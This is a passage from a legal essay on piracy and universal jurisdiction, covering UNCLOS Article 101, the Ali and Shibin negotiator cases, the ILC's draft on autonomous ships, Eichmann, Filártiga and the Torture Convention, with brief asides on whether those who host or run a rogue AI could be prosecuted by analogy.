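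Piracy on the high seas requires two ships, so people who seize the ship they are travelling on aren't pirates. In 1985 four Palestinian gunmen who had boarded the Italian liner *Achille Lauro* as passengers hijacked it and killed an American. There was no second ship, and states responded in 1988 with a separate treaty on unlawful acts against the safety of navigation, which requires neither a second ship nor private ends. The piracy definition also covers acts in a place outside every state's jurisdiction, without requiring another ship. The drafters had unclaimed islands and coasts in mind. The high seas are also outside every state's jurisdiction, so applying this part of the definition to hijackings there would make the two-ship rule redundant.

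**The high seas.** An attack inside a state's territorial sea, which extends at most 12 nautical miles from shore, is armed robbery at sea rather than piracy, and the coastal state handles it. The exclusive economic zone extends beyond that, up to 200 miles from shore, and there the coastal state controls fishing and other resources. The United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS* explains that Article 58(2) applies the piracy rules in that zone too. AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states, notes that an arbitral tribunal confirmed this in 2020 in a dispute between Italy and India.

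Under Article 101(a), the attackers must be the crew or passengers of a ship or aircraft. Somebody who fires a rocket from a beach at a passing tanker may be a murderer or a terrorist under other laws, but is not a pirate under this article.

The Institute of International Law (2023) noted in its preparatory work that the definition of piracy leaves out much private violence at sea, and that widening it would mean amending the convention. The convention leaves most of the omitted cases to a state that already has authority over them, such as the coastal state in its own waters or the flag state aboard its own ships. The servers that run an AI system are on some state's territory, so the ordinary AI incident looks more like armed robbery in a harbour than piracy.

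### Boarding, seizing and paying for mistakes

A ship on the high seas is normally under the jurisdiction of only the state whose flag it flies. Piracy is one of the few exceptions. Under Article 110, a warship with reasonable grounds to suspect piracy may stop a foreign ship, send an officer to check its papers and, if suspicion remains, search it. Under Article 105, any state may seize a pirate ship, or a ship that pirates have captured and still control, and may arrest the people and seize the property on board.

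Private citizens have lost the right that Belli gave them in 1563 to attack pirates on sight. Article 107 of the *UN Convention on the Law of the Sea* reserves seizures for warships, military aircraft, and other craft "clearly marked and identifiable as being on government service" and authorised to make them. A merchant crew may still defend itself. The Institute of International Law believes the crew may also detain its attackers, and even their ship, until it can hand them over to the authorities. The Institute would limit force during an arrest to what is necessary and reasonable.

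A warship may not follow pirates into another state's territorial sea without that state's permission. From 2008, UN Security Council resolutions let foreign navies enter Somali waters to pursue pirates, with the consent of Somalia's transitional government.

Under Article 106 of the convention, a state that seizes a ship on suspicion of piracy without adequate grounds is liable to the ship's flag state for the loss. Article 110 requires compensation for a boarding if the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it. A pirate ship doesn't automatically lose its nationality, because Article 104 leaves that to the law of the flag state. But a small boat that flies no flag may have no government to claim for it under Article 106. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report*, told the Commission that a draft article on pursuit into territorial waters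 was inconsistent with Article 106, because it would have compensated the owner of a wrongly stopped ship rather than the flag state.

The rule on liability makes the power to seize more tolerable. Any navy may seize a ship it suspects of piracy without first asking the flag state, but the flag state has a claim if the suspicion was groundless.

### May any state hold the trial?

Article 105 lets "every State" seize a pirate ship, but it says that "the courts of the State which carried out the seizure" may decide on the penalties. Some lawyers conclude that only the seizing state may hold the trial. If they are right, piracy is a weaker precedent for universal jurisdiction than it is reputed to be, because a state could not try a pirate it merely found living on its territory. Their reading would also cast doubt on the arrangements under which European and American warships handed captured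 Somalis to Kenya and other countries in the region for trial.

The D.C. Circuit considered a version of this argument in the case of Ali Mohamed Ali, a Somali negotiator whom US agents had arrested at an airport near Washington. Ali contended that Article 105 confined universal jurisdiction to conduct on the high seas. The judges disagreed, reasoning that the mention of the high seas confirms that states may arrest pirates even there and does not limit whom courts may try. Under Ali's reading, states could not prosecute undisputed pirates they find within their own borders.

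There are other reasons to prefer the broad view. The sentence about courts sets out what the seizing state may do, but it doesn't contain the word "only". One can read it as settling whose law fixes the penalty and what happens to the ship. *Smith* and Moore's dissent both give the power to all nations. Shearer recalls that Gilbert Guillaume, then president of the International Court of Justice, called piracy the one true case of universal jurisdiction in customary law. The Harvard draft went further and expressly let any state with lawful custody of a suspect prosecute. The 1982 convention has no equivalent article, perhaps because the drafters rejected it or perhaps because they thought it too obvious to state, so either side can cite the omission.

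The International Law Commission has not fully resolved which states may try pirates. Fife (2026) presented the work of the Commission's drafting committee in *Prevention and Repression of Piracy and Armed Robbery at Sea*. He accepted that customary law gives states universal jurisdiction over piracy, but he also described Article 105 as essentially giving the seizing state the power to try pirates "in all circumstances". The committee's draft article 5 would require each state to establish jurisdiction over piracy. It would also let the courts of the seizing state, and those of other states under transfer agreements, decide on penalties. The committee left out the words "universal jurisdiction" to avoid the wider dispute over what they mean.

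The broad reading seems right as a matter of law. State practice supports it less strongly than doctrine does, because modern pirates have mostly stood trial in states that captured them, had some link to the attack, or agreed to receive them. A state that tried a pirate on any other basis would have good legal authority but few modern precedents.

States also have no duty to use their power to try pirates. Oyarzábal recalled the Commission's earlier observation that the convention permits states to treat piracy as a crime but doesn't require it. Article 100 requires them only to cooperate "to the fullest possible extent" in repressing it. The Institute of International Law would derive from those words what is in effect a duty to extradite or prosecute. In its view, a state that has detained a suspect must put the case to its prosecutors or transfer the suspect to a state that will investigate.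 The Commission's committee would oblige states to give their courts jurisdiction, but not to use it.

### Helpers who stayed on shore

The men who boarded ships off Somalia were often the least important people in the piracy business. Investors paid for the boats, and English-speaking negotiators dealt with the shipowners. In 2013, two American appeals courts had to decide whether a negotiator who took no part in an attack at sea could be guilty of piracy.

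Ali boarded the *CEC Future*, a Danish-owned cargo ship, two days after pirates captured it in the Gulf of Aden in November 2008. He interpreted for the pirates and negotiated with the owners, who paid $1.7 million after an opening demand of $7 million. Ali received $16,500 of the ransom and another $75,000 separately. He claimed that he had merely defused a tense situation. While he was aboard, the ship left territorial waters for only a few minutes. He later became a senior education official in Somaliland, a breakaway region, and US agents lured him to America by inviting him to a sham education conference.

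According to the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Mohammad Saaili Shibin* (2013), Mohammad Shibin spent most of seven months in 2010 aboard the *Marida Marguerite*, a captured German ship in Somali waters. He negotiated a $5 million ransom and took part in torturing the crew to get it. In February 2011, pirates seized an American yacht, the *Quest*, and gave the US Navy Shibin's phone number, saying he was their negotiator. They killed the four Americans aboard when the navy closed in. Shibin was on land throughout the hijacking, but his phone contained a text message announcing the capture and searches about the yacht's value and its owners.

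Both men argued that a helper commits piracy only if he helps while on the high seas. Both courts rejected this, mainly because of the wording of Article 101. Paragraph (a) expressly requires the attack to take place on the high seas, but paragraph (c), on inciting or intentionally facilitating an attack, has no geographical limit, so the help can be given elsewhere. The Fourth Circuit compared Shibin to the driver of a getaway car, who can be guilty of a bank robbery without entering the bank. It also cited resolution 1976 of 2011, in which the Security Council called for the prosecution of those who finance, plan or profit from Somali piracy and recognised that people who intentionally facilitate piracy are themselves engaging in it.

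The defendants had a respectable historical argument. The Harvard scholars, whose draft was a basis for Article 101, wrote in their comment that facilitation falls under every state's jurisdiction only if it takes place outside any state's territory. The D.C. Circuit refused to follow "eighty-year-old scholarship" over the plain text of a later treaty. Ali's *Petition for Rehearing* (2013) pointed out that prosecutors had not used the piracy statute between 1820 and 2009, and relied on the trial judge's view that the statute applied only to conduct on the high seas. The judge had also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

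In *A second avenue to assert universal jurisdiction over negotiators*, Bellish argued that a court relying only on universal jurisdiction needs proof that the defendant helped the pirates while on the high seas. He accepted another route to universal jurisdiction over negotiators who had agreed in advance to work for the pirates. The blog post *DC Circuit publishes Ali appeal* (2013) likewise rejected the Ali ruling's treatment of helpers on land, but accepted the rest of the ruling.

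These objections draw on Moore's reason for letting any state act, which is that nobody governs the high seas. A negotiator in a Somali port is in Somalia, whose courts have the first claim to him, even if they are weak. The D.C. Circuit itself wrote that piracy is so threatening because it happens beyond every state's territorial authority, which is not true of what Ali did. The court gave a practical answer, that punishing the desperate men in the boats while sparing the organisers ashore would defeat the purpose of the law.

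The courts' reading of the text is more persuasive, and the Institute of International Law adopted the same reading ten years later. The two rulings are weaker as evidence of worldwide custom, since both come from one country. They also don't permit an arrest on foreign soil. Forces in Somalia detained Shibin and local police handed him to the FBI, while Ali flew to the United States himself.

The rulings have limits that matter for anyone who wants to reuse them. The D.C. Circuit threw out the charge of conspiracy to commit piracy, because Article 101 covers facilitation but not mere agreement, and a state can't enlarge a universal crime by adding its own forms of liability. When a prosecution rests on universal jurisdiction, every part of the offence has to come from international law. (Hostage taking was different. Congress had a treaty and a clear statute behind it, so prosecutors didn't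 need universal jurisdiction for those charges.)

Ali had arrived after the capture, which raised the further question of whether he could still have aided the piracy. The trial court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, ruled in October 2013 that piracy is a continuing offence, so a person can aid it even if nothing more happens on the high seas. The following month a jury acquitted Ali of piracy but failed to agree on hostage taking, and the government later dropped the case. Shibin is serving multiple life sentences.

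Shibin knew exactly whom he was working for, so neither appeal settled how much a more distant helper must know. The convention requires facilitation to be intentional, which should protect a shopkeeper who sells fuel to a stranger, but it is unclear whether it protects a supplier who suspects piracy and doesn't ask. Paparinskis (2023), in *Prevention and repression of piracy and armed robbery at sea*, listed financing pirates and disposing of their loot among the matters on which the meaning of facilitation needs clarifying. Under this model, the host or enabler of a rogue AI could not use distance from the harm as a defence, but might be able to use ignorance.

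### The Commission's draft, and ships with no one aboard

The International Law Commission took up piracy again in 2022. In 2023 it provisionally adopted three draft articles, including a definition that repeats Article 101 word for word. Its rapporteur, Yacouba Cissé, had proposed extending the definition to any other act that national or international law defines as piracy, but the drafting committee refused. Paparinskis explained that such a clause would conflict with the principle that a criminal law must clearly define what it forbids. Cissé resigned in 2024. His successor, Louis Savadogo, proposed eighteen more articles in 2026, according to the Commission's *Prevention and repression of piracy and armed robbery at sea*.

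The drafting committee has approved six provisions from that batch. Besides the article on trials, they cover crewless craft, national criminal laws, armed robbery at sea, other grounds of jurisdiction and cooperation. The article on national criminal laws would have states criminalise attempts and conspiracy, but it does not change the definition of piracy, so it may not resolve the D.C. Circuit's objection to trying foreigners for conspiracy. When Fife presented the texts on 17 July 2026, he asked the Commission only to take note of them. The texts are not binding, and the Commission has not finished its first reading.

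The article on crewless craft, provisionally numbered 3bis, is the closest the law of piracy has come to addressing AI. It provides that piracy "may be committed by or against an autonomous or remotely operated ship or aircraft". The committee understood "autonomous" to include craft controlled by artificial intelligence, but declined to define the terms because new technology would soon make any definition outdated. It also dropped the rapporteur's reference to "maritime cybercrime" as too broad, though it accepted that some cyberattacks at sea could amount to piracy or assist it. The Institute of International Law had already concluded that, with the necessary adjustments, the absence of a crew makes no difference.

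Article 101 covers an attack against a crewless ship, because it protects ships and property as well as people. It is less clear whether it covers an attack by a crewless ship, because the definition requires an act by "the crew or the passengers", and a drone has neither. One could treat the person at the controls as crew, wherever that person sits. This is sensible for a remote pilot who steers an armed boat at a tanker from a house on the coast, but it stretches the word "crew", and criminal courts are supposed to be wary of stretching words against a defendant. Oyarzábal thought that the new article should merely confirm that the existing definitions are broad enough, but this assumes that they already cover attacks by crewless ships.

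Article 101(b) does not avoid the crew requirement, even though a person can take part in operating a ship without being aboard. The ship must be a pirate ship, and under Article 103 that depends on whether the people in control of it intend to use it, or have already used it, to commit one of the acts in Article 101.

*Maritime Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) notes that a warship must by definition have a crew under military discipline. A naval drone may not qualify, but it could still seize a pirate ship as a marked and authorised craft on government service.

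Suppose an AI system steers a cargo drone into another ship and no person wanted or foresaw it. Draft article 3bis would remove any doubt that an autonomous craft can be used to commit piracy, but there would still be no person who acted for private ends. The test in Article 103 is what the people in control of the ship intend, and here nobody intends an attack and perhaps nobody is in control. The owner might be liable for negligence under some national law. But a host or supplier can't have facilitated piracy under Article 101(c) if nobody committed an act of piracy.

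## From piracy to slave trading, war crimes and torture

In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law American judges often follow, listed piracy as the only crime that any state could try. Its 1987 list also included the slave trade, genocide, war crimes and attacks on aircraft, as Kontorovich records. These crimes joined the list in different ways. Legislators called the slave trade piracy in their statutes, diplomats wrote treaties that required states to prosecute, and judges argued that the reason for trying pirates applied to people who had done far worse. The method matters because a statute binds only people subject to the state that passed it and a treaty binds only the states that joined it, while a rule of custom can bind every state.

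### Calling slave traders pirates

In May 1820 Congress made slave trading a form of piracy, punishable by death. The law covered American citizens who served on any slave ship, and anyone who served on a slave ship that Americans owned. Jurisdiction therefore rested on the ordinary grounds of citizenship or ownership. Calling the crime piracy increased the penalty but gave American courts no power over foreigners on foreign ships. The government hanged only one man under the law, Nathaniel Gordon, a captain from Maine, in 1862.

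In *The Antelope* (1825), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that if the law of nations still allowed the slave trade, the trade could not in itself be piracy. A state could make it piracy by statute, but only for people within that state's authority. Three years earlier, Justice Joseph Story had heard the case of *La Jeune Eugénie*, a slave ship that the US Navy had seized off the coast of Africa. The ship had a French flag and French papers. Story condemned the trade and concluded that the ship was really American, but he still handed it over to the king of France, whose ministers had demanded it. In Kontorovich's reading, Story thought slave trading atrocious but still would not decide a case that another government wanted for itself.

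Britain needed the consent of foreign governments to stop their slave ships, so it signed treaties that let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships. Many of these treaties also set up mixed courts, with judges from both countries, to condemn the slave ships. Some declared the slave trade to be piracy, including one with Brazil in 1826 and one with Austria, France, Prussia and Russia in 1841, which France never ratified. Kontorovich models his idea of delegated jurisdiction on these arrangements. He points out that the treaties would have been unnecessary if any state could already try any slave trader, and that Spain, a major maritime power, still had a legal slave trade.

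Brazil and Britain later quarrelled over what the word "piracy" in their treaty allowed. When the arrangement for mixed courts lapsed in 1845, Parliament relied on the piracy clause to let British courts condemn Brazilian slave ships. Brazil protested that it had never agreed to this. The Royal Navy enforced the law anyway, but because Britain acted by force over Brazil's objection, the episode is poor evidence that all states shared such a right.

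The modern law of the sea still treats piracy and slave trading differently. A warship may board a foreign ship that it suspects of either crime, but it may seize the ship and arrest those aboard only for piracy. Kontorovich accepts that the worldwide condemnation of slavery is now a good argument for letting any state try slave traders, but he denies that states recognised such a power in the nineteenth century. A parliament that declared it "piracy" to run an uncontrolled AI system would be in the same position as Congress when it declared slave trading to be piracy in 1820.

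### War crimes and the duty to search for suspects

The case for universal jurisdiction was stronger for war crimes, because states at war had long tried captured enemy soldiers for breaking the laws of war, though the victims were usually the prosecuting state's own soldiers or civilians. In 1922 five naval powers signed a treaty on submarine warfare under which any power could punish unlawful attacks on merchant ships "as if for an act of piracy", but it never came into force. Kontorovich doubts that the drafters were thinking about jurisdiction, and thinks they chose the comparison to express how wicked the attacks were.

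After the Second World War, Allied courts tried Germans for crimes whose victims were often not Allied nationals. The published report of a British military trial at Almelo, in the Netherlands, refers to a "general doctrine called Universality of Jurisdiction" and gives piracy as an example. Kontorovich identifies such references as the first time courts used piracy to justify trying another crime. But these courts usually had other grounds for jurisdiction, since the Allies governed Germany after its surrender and many of the victims were their own people. The main tribunal at Nuremberg barely mentioned universality. The trials are therefore weak evidence that a country with no part in the war could have held them.

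The Geneva Conventions of 1949 settled that question for some war crimes. Each of the four conventions lists "grave breaches", such as wilful killing, torture and biological experiments, and the convention on civilians adds hostage-taking and unlawful deportation. Every party must make these acts crimes, search for the suspects and bring them before its own courts "regardless of their nationality". It may instead hand a suspect to another party that has enough evidence for a case. Neutral countries have the same duty as those that fought.

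Kontorovich regards this as still only delegation among states that signed a treaty. But he allows that delegated jurisdiction could become universal if all states granted it to all others and could not take it back. The Geneva Conventions come close to this. Practically every state has joined them, and although a state may withdraw, none has. For grave breaches, it therefore makes little practical difference whether the power is called delegated or universal.

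The articles apply only to wars between states and to occupations, and only when the victims are people whom the conventions protect, such as prisoners of war or civilians in enemy hands. A massacre in a civil war is therefore not a grave breach. The articles cover people who order the acts as well as those who carry them out, but they do not mention people who only help.

### The Eichmann judgments

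Israel tried Adolf Eichmann under a 1950 law against Nazis and their collaborators. He was not Israeli, and he had committed his crimes in Europe before Israel existed. According to Amnesty International's *Eichmann Supreme Court Judgment* (2012), no court had by then decided a universal jurisdiction case for more than a decade.

The District Court in Jerusalem, which convicted Adolf Eichmann in December 1961, gave two grounds for its jurisdiction. The first was that his crimes were offences against the law of nations, which depended on national courts for enforcement because no international criminal court existed. The second was Israel's special connection to the crimes, because the Nazis had set out to exterminate the Jewish people. A court in Peru or Japan could not have relied on the second ground, so the case is a less pure example of universal jurisdiction than its fame suggests.

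The Supreme Court of Israel rejected Eichmann's appeal in May 1962. In the *Eichmann Appeals Judgement* (1962), the judges followed the *Lotus* case and found no agreed rule against trying a foreigner for crimes committed abroad. They added that if such a rule existed, a breach would violate the rights of Eichmann's state and not his own. They then tried to show that international law positively authorised the trial.

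To do this they set out four opinions about how far universal jurisdiction extends. Some lawyers confined it to piracy. The Harvard research project would have allowed it for any serious crime, but only as a fallback, after the prosecuting state had offered to extradite the suspect to the country where the crime took place. Others extended it to every offence under the law of nations. The British jurist Hersch Lauterpacht wanted to include heinous ordinary crimes where extradition had failed, though he admitted that this was not yet the law. The judges concluded that Israel could try Eichmann despite these differences. This conclusion is incompatible with the first opinion, which excludes every crime except piracy. It is more plausible on the Harvard view, because Eichmann's lawyer had asked West Germany to claim him for trial and it had refused.

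The Supreme Court of Israel then said that any state may try a pirate because all states share a vital interest in the safety of people at sea and of trade between nations. A state that punishes a pirate acts as "the organ and agent of the international community". The judges reasoned that crimes against humanity damage a common interest even more seriously, because atrocities on such a scale can undermine the international community.

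Kontorovich reads the judgment as basing the piracy rule on the "injurious and murderous effect" of the crime, and criticises the court for offering no historical evidence. This reading seems unfair, because the judges used almost those words about the Nazi crimes and justified the piracy rule by the shared interest in safe navigation. A different weakness in the court's argument is that it applied only part of the Harvard passage it quoted. The passage justifies the rule by this common interest and also by the lack of territorial jurisdiction on the high seas, but the court applied only the common interest to Eichmann, whose crimes took place on land that states governed.

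The Genocide Convention of 1948 posed another difficulty, because Article VI provides for trial in the state where the genocide took place or before an international tribunal, but does not mention trial in other states. The Israeli courts held that the article sets a minimum duty and leaves intact any wider powers states have under customary international law. Most international lawyers now accept this reading.

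### A civil suit in New York

The next comparison with piracy came in a civil suit for damages. In 1976 a Paraguayan police official, Américo Peña-Irala, allegedly tortured to death Joelito Filártiga, the seventeen-year-old son of a government critic. Peña-Irala later came to the United States on a visitor's visa, and Joelito's father and sister, who had applied for asylum there, sued him in New York. All the parties were Paraguayan, and the torture had taken place in Paraguay. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it in *Filartiga v. Pena-Irala* (1980).

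The family relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in American courts over wrongs that violate the law of nations. The court held that torture by an official violates customary international law, whether the victim is a foreigner or a fellow citizen. According to the International Crimes Database, the court found that the statute applies whenever a foreigner finds an alleged torturer and serves him with legal papers in the United States. The court wrote that "for purposes of civil liability" the torturer had become, like the pirate and the slave trader, *hostis humani generis*. The eventual award was more than $10 million, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Filartiga vs Pena-Irala*.

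People who quote that sentence often miss the limit set by its opening words. The judges were deciding who could be sued, and did not have to decide whether the United States could imprison a Paraguayan for torture in Paraguay. The comparison with slave traders was also doubtful, since states had never agreed that any state could try a slave trader. Kontorovich adds that the judges cited treaties and UN declarations to prove that the world abhors torture, but offered no evidence that it had abhorred piracy in the same way, or that abhorrence was why any state could try pirates.

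The US Supreme Court quoted the comparison with approval in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), but the majority told judges to be slow to recognise new claims, partly because such cases can affect foreign relations and partly because Congress had not encouraged them (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 2005). In 2013 the Court ruled that the statute is presumed not to cover conduct abroad, so few suits like the Filártigas' can now succeed.

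### Extradite or prosecute under the Torture Convention

The UN Convention against Torture, adopted in 1984, covers criminal cases directly and does not rely on a comparison with pirates. Its parties must criminalize torture, attempted torture and complicity in torture. Articles 5 to 7 set out what a state must do with a suspect.

Article 5 of the UN Convention against Torture requires a state to give its courts jurisdiction over torture committed on its territory, aboard its ships or aircraft, or by its nationals. The state may also give them jurisdiction when the victim is its national. If a suspect is on its territory and it does not extradite that person to a country with one of these links to the crime, its own courts must have jurisdiction, even if the state has no such link itself.

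Under Article 6, once a state has examined the information and is satisfied that the circumstances warrant it, it must detain the suspect or otherwise make sure that the suspect stays. It must immediately open a preliminary inquiry and notify the countries that have an ordinary link to the case. Under Article 7, if the state does not extradite the suspect, it must submit the case to its prosecutors. In deciding whether to prosecute, they must treat the case like any other serious crime under national law, and may not accept weaker evidence because the state's only link to the case is the suspect's presence.

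Suppose a retired police chief accused of torturing prisoners in his own country moves to another. The second country may send him home for trial. If it does not, it must investigate and submit the case to its prosecutors, who may still decide that the evidence is too weak. This duty applies even if no one has requested his extradition. In the Habré case, the International Court of Justice described extradition as an option and submission to prosecutors as an obligation.

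The convention defines torture as severe pain or suffering inflicted intentionally, for purposes such as punishment or extracting a confession, with the involvement or acquiescence of a public official. Under this definition, a kidnapper who acts alone does not commit torture. The definition also excludes most people who might run or host a rogue AI, unless they were working with a government.

### What custom permits beyond the treaties

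The cases that treaties oblige states to prosecute often differ from those that custom permits them to prosecute. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to pursue grave breaches in wars between states. According to the Red Cross's study of customary law, custom now also permits, but does not oblige, any state to try serious war crimes committed in civil wars. The Genocide Convention requires the state where a genocide took place to try it, while custom lets other states do so. Crimes against humanity have no general treaty yet, although the UN plans to hold a conference in 2028 and 2029 to negotiate one. Until states join such a treaty, a country that wants to try a foreigner for a crime against humanity committed abroad will usually have to rely on custom.

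The best-known statement on torture in customary international law comes from the *Furundžija* case (1998), in which judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that every state is entitled to investigate, prosecute and punish torturers. They reasoned that torture is forbidden so absolutely that states may not make treaties permitting it, and that it would be inconsistent to then stop states from punishing it. Kontorovich quotes the passage as an example of basing jurisdiction on a moral ranking of crimes. The argument is weaker than the judges suggested, because a rule that no state may permit torture does not settle which state may punish it. The tribunal also had no need to decide the point, since its own authority came from the Security Council.

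The distinction affects who can complain. Belgium could take Senegal to court over Habré because both had joined the convention, but it could not have complained if Senegal had declined to use a customary power. A government that wanted to make sure other countries prosecuted the people behind a rogue AI would need a treaty, even if custom already allowed those countries to act.

### Where the courts stopped

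Terrorism seemed a natural next crime to bring under universal jurisdiction. In 1988 a federal judge in Washington, quoted by Kontorovich, held that hijacking aircraft was "so heinous and so widely condemned" that any state could try it. In 2003 the appeals court that had decided Filártiga took a stricter view in *United States v. Yousef*.

In December 1994 Ramzi Yousef planted a bomb on a Philippine airliner flying to Japan, killing a Japanese passenger. He was testing a device for a plot to blow up a dozen American airliners. The trial judge relied partly on universal jurisdiction for the Philippine bombing, but the appeals court rejected that ground. It held that universal jurisdiction covers only crimes that the whole world condemns and that happen either outside any state's territory or where no state can punish them, as in wartime. Terrorism did not qualify, partly because governments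 had never agreed on a definition. The court also refused to extend universal jurisdiction to aircraft bombing by analogy with piracy.

Yousef still lost his appeal. The United States had joined a treaty that required it to prosecute or extradite people suspected of sabotaging aircraft, and Congress had passed a law to implement it. Kontorovich (2004), in *A Positive Theory of Universal Jurisdiction*, quotes the court as also relying on the protective principle, because the bombing had been a rehearsal for an attack on the United States.

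The ruling is hard to reconcile with how the law has treated torture. Paraguay had police and courts in 1976, so Joelito Filártiga's death satisfies the second part of the test only if a government that protects its torturers counts as unable to punish them. The ruling also did not settle whether terrorism qualifies, since the American Law Institute's 2018 edition includes "certain acts of terrorism" among the crimes of universal concern. Some acts, such as hijacking, have precise treaty definitions even though terrorism in general has none. The court's objection to vague crimes is the most persuasive part of the judgment, and it would apply to an offence of "letting an AI go rogue" unless states had first agreed on what that meant.

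### Privateers and the trouble with the analogy

In Filártiga and many later cases, courts assumed that any state could try pirates because piracy was exceptionally wicked. Kontorovich disputes this by comparing pirates with privateers. From the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, almost anyone who posted a bond could get a privateer's licence. After a privateer captured a ship, a prize court checked that the capture was within the licence's terms and sold the ship, and the buyer got good title even against the original owner. The government usually took about a tenth of the proceeds.

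Privateers robbed ships as pirates did, and were often the same men. Captain Johnson's history of the pirates, which Kontorovich attributes to Daniel Defoe, called wartime privateers a nursery for pirates in peacetime. But no state claimed universal jurisdiction over privateers, and their captors normally sent them home eventually. Even a privateer who attacked a neutral ship without permission usually only had to pay damages at home. Kontorovich remarks that the signature of "a third-tier official of a second-rate province" could make the difference between a pirate and a privateer, whereas no such signature could excuse genocide. He concludes that states did not regard robbery at sea as the kind of evil that any court should be able to punish.

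Kontorovich's other main evidence is *United States v. Furlong* (1820), in which Justice William Johnson wrote that all nations could try robbery at sea but not murder, which was "too abhorrent to the feelings of man" to need universal jurisdiction. In Kontorovich's reconstruction of the reasoning, a murder victim's own country will want to avenge the killing and will resent a foreign court that tries the case first, whereas the losses from a robbery are spread among shipowners, insurers and traders, and perhaps no single country will bother to prosecute. The remark was not necessary to the decision, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the worst crimes were always the ones subject to universal jurisdiction.

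One reply, based on Luban's account of piracy, is that a licence removed the defiance of state authority that made piracy wrong. Kontorovich anticipates a similar reply and grants that official permission can change the morality of an act, as when a state collects taxes or fights a war. But he argues that people at the time rejected the distinction and described piracy as privateering without a commission.

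Luban's reply explains how piracy could be seriously wrong while privateering was lawful, but it does not help the comparison between piracy and modern crimes. If a state's permission removes the wrong in piracy, then a torturer acting on a state's orders resembles a privateer more than a pirate. This is one reason Luban prefers the tyrant as a precedent.

Records of piracy trials give the analogy some support. Chadwick, in *Theorising Universal Jurisdiction*, argues that European rulers mostly tolerated pirates until about 1700 and then came to see them as a threat to all trading states. At the trial of Captain William Kidd in 1701, and at similar trials in the next few decades, pirates were described as enemies of all mankind. A Scottish court that tried the English captain Thomas Green in 1705 said all mankind had an interest in pursuing pirates. Chadwick concludes that people of the time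 did think piracy heinous, though for different reasons from those that apply to genocide.

The trials are better evidence of what prosecutors and judges said than of why the rule existed. Chadwick acknowledges that the crisis may have been partly manufactured. Kidd had sailed with a royal commission, and the British authorities were under pressure from the Mughal emperor over a ship Kidd had taken. Historians generally think Green was innocent and that Scotland hanged him amid a bitter quarrel with England. Kontorovich warns against relying on strong language from judges, since American courts have called crimes as different as kidnapping and jury-tampering "heinous".

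Hannah Arendt raised a separate objection that would hold even if everyone had thought piracy the worst of crimes. Unlike a pirate, who works for himself and obeys no flag, Eichmann served a government and followed its laws. Arendt thought that treating him as a pirate avoided the real difficulty of the case, which was how to judge crimes that a state had ordered and made legal. Kontorovich thinks this point is irrelevant to the courts' analogy, which depends on the wickedness of the act and not on who commits it. But the difference matters a great deal in practice, because foreign governments rarely object when another state hangs a pirate but object strongly when it indicts their officials.

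Kontorovich's history is a convincing criticism of Filártiga but a much weaker case against modern universal jurisdiction, because states can agree to new rules for new reasons. The Geneva and torture conventions bind their parties whether or not piracy was historically considered heinous. Kontorovich himself says that he has not shown the modern doctrine to be undesirable, only that its supporters need another justification. The history is most damaging to claims that go beyond what states have accepted, because a court that adds a crime by analogy with piracy has no agreement between states to support it.

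### Four reasons for letting any state try a crime

**Heinousness** is the usual reason given for universal jurisdiction in modern cases. It fits genocide, crimes against humanity, torture and the worst war crimes, and it would fit the slave trade, but it fits piracy badly, for the reasons Kontorovich gives. It also has no clear threshold. Kontorovich notes that courts have asked whether a crime "shocks the conscience" or attracts universal abhorrence, and have added new crimes case by case. The heinousness of a crime explains why someone should punish it, but not why a country with no connection to it should. To justify that, supporters usually have to add that the state with the best claim to prosecute won't act.

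Judge Moore reasoned that any state may try a crime committed **outside all territory** because doing so intrudes on no local court. This reason fits piracy best. Kontorovich objects that pirates robbed ships, and a ship falls under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, so some state could always have tried them on ordinary grounds. In his view, the high seas mattered because they were expensive to police and easy to escape across. Nor did the fact that a murder happened at sea give every state the right to try it. Moore's reason doesn't fit torture in a police station or genocide in a governed country, though the judges in Yousef stretched it to cover places where no state can punish crimes.

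Another explanation is that **no state protects the offender**. Home states had little reason to defend pirates, who had refused a licence that was easy to get, competed with their own governments' privateers and paid those governments nothing. Kontorovich reads Chief Justice Marshall's claim that pirates "throw off their national character" as referring to this lack of protection. He calls the claim a fiction because the defendant in that case, Ralph Klintock, was an American whom American courts could have tried anyway.

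This reason fits pirates, terrorist groups without a government behind them, and militias in countries where the state has collapsed. It also fits Eichmann at the time of his trial, when West Germany would not seek his extradition, though not at the time of his crimes. It fits serving officials worst. Kontorovich tentatively proposes to rebuild universal jurisdiction on this basis, but only for crimes whose victims come from many countries. He concedes that the victims' governments may still want to hold the trial themselves. An AI operator would meet both of his conditions if every government had disowned it and its system had done harm in many countries, but a company with a government willing to defend it would not.

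The last reason is that **a link exists but is hard to prove**. A pirate crew might come from six countries and carry several flags and forged papers. When it was caught selling stolen goods, the witnesses to its robberies could be on the other side of the world. Kontorovich argues that universal jurisdiction let courts presume a link that probably existed. In *United States v. Holmes* (1820), the attackers' ship came from Baltimore and one captain was American, but nobody could prove which country the ship belonged to. The Supreme Court put the burden of proving the ship's nationality on the prisoners.

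This theory also explains why states kept a rule they almost never used in its pure form. The historian Alfred Rubin, whom Kontorovich cites, found fewer than five such piracy cases in three hundred years. A country that tries pirates who have not harmed it pays for the trial, while other countries get most of the benefit. Britain was reluctant to pay even to protect its own ships. In the early twentieth century it charged British shipping companies in China for guards against pirates, and the companies sued to get their money back and lost.

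But a presumption that the accused can rebut is narrower than universal jurisdiction. On this theory, pirates who proved that they were Spaniards who had robbed only Spaniards would have to go free, which is hard to reconcile with what the Supreme Court said in *Smith* in the same year as *Holmes*. The theory rests largely on a handful of American cases, and Kontorovich accepts that it does not account for every use of the rule. It might fit smugglers on boats that no country will acknowledge. It does not fit torture or genocide, because everyone usually knows which country the crime took place in. It also does not fit most harm by a rogue AI. A country whose hospitals lose their computers can easily prove its connection to the crime. Proving who was running the system would be much harder, and a presumption about jurisdiction would not help with that.

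## How a universal jurisdiction case is brought, and how often it happens

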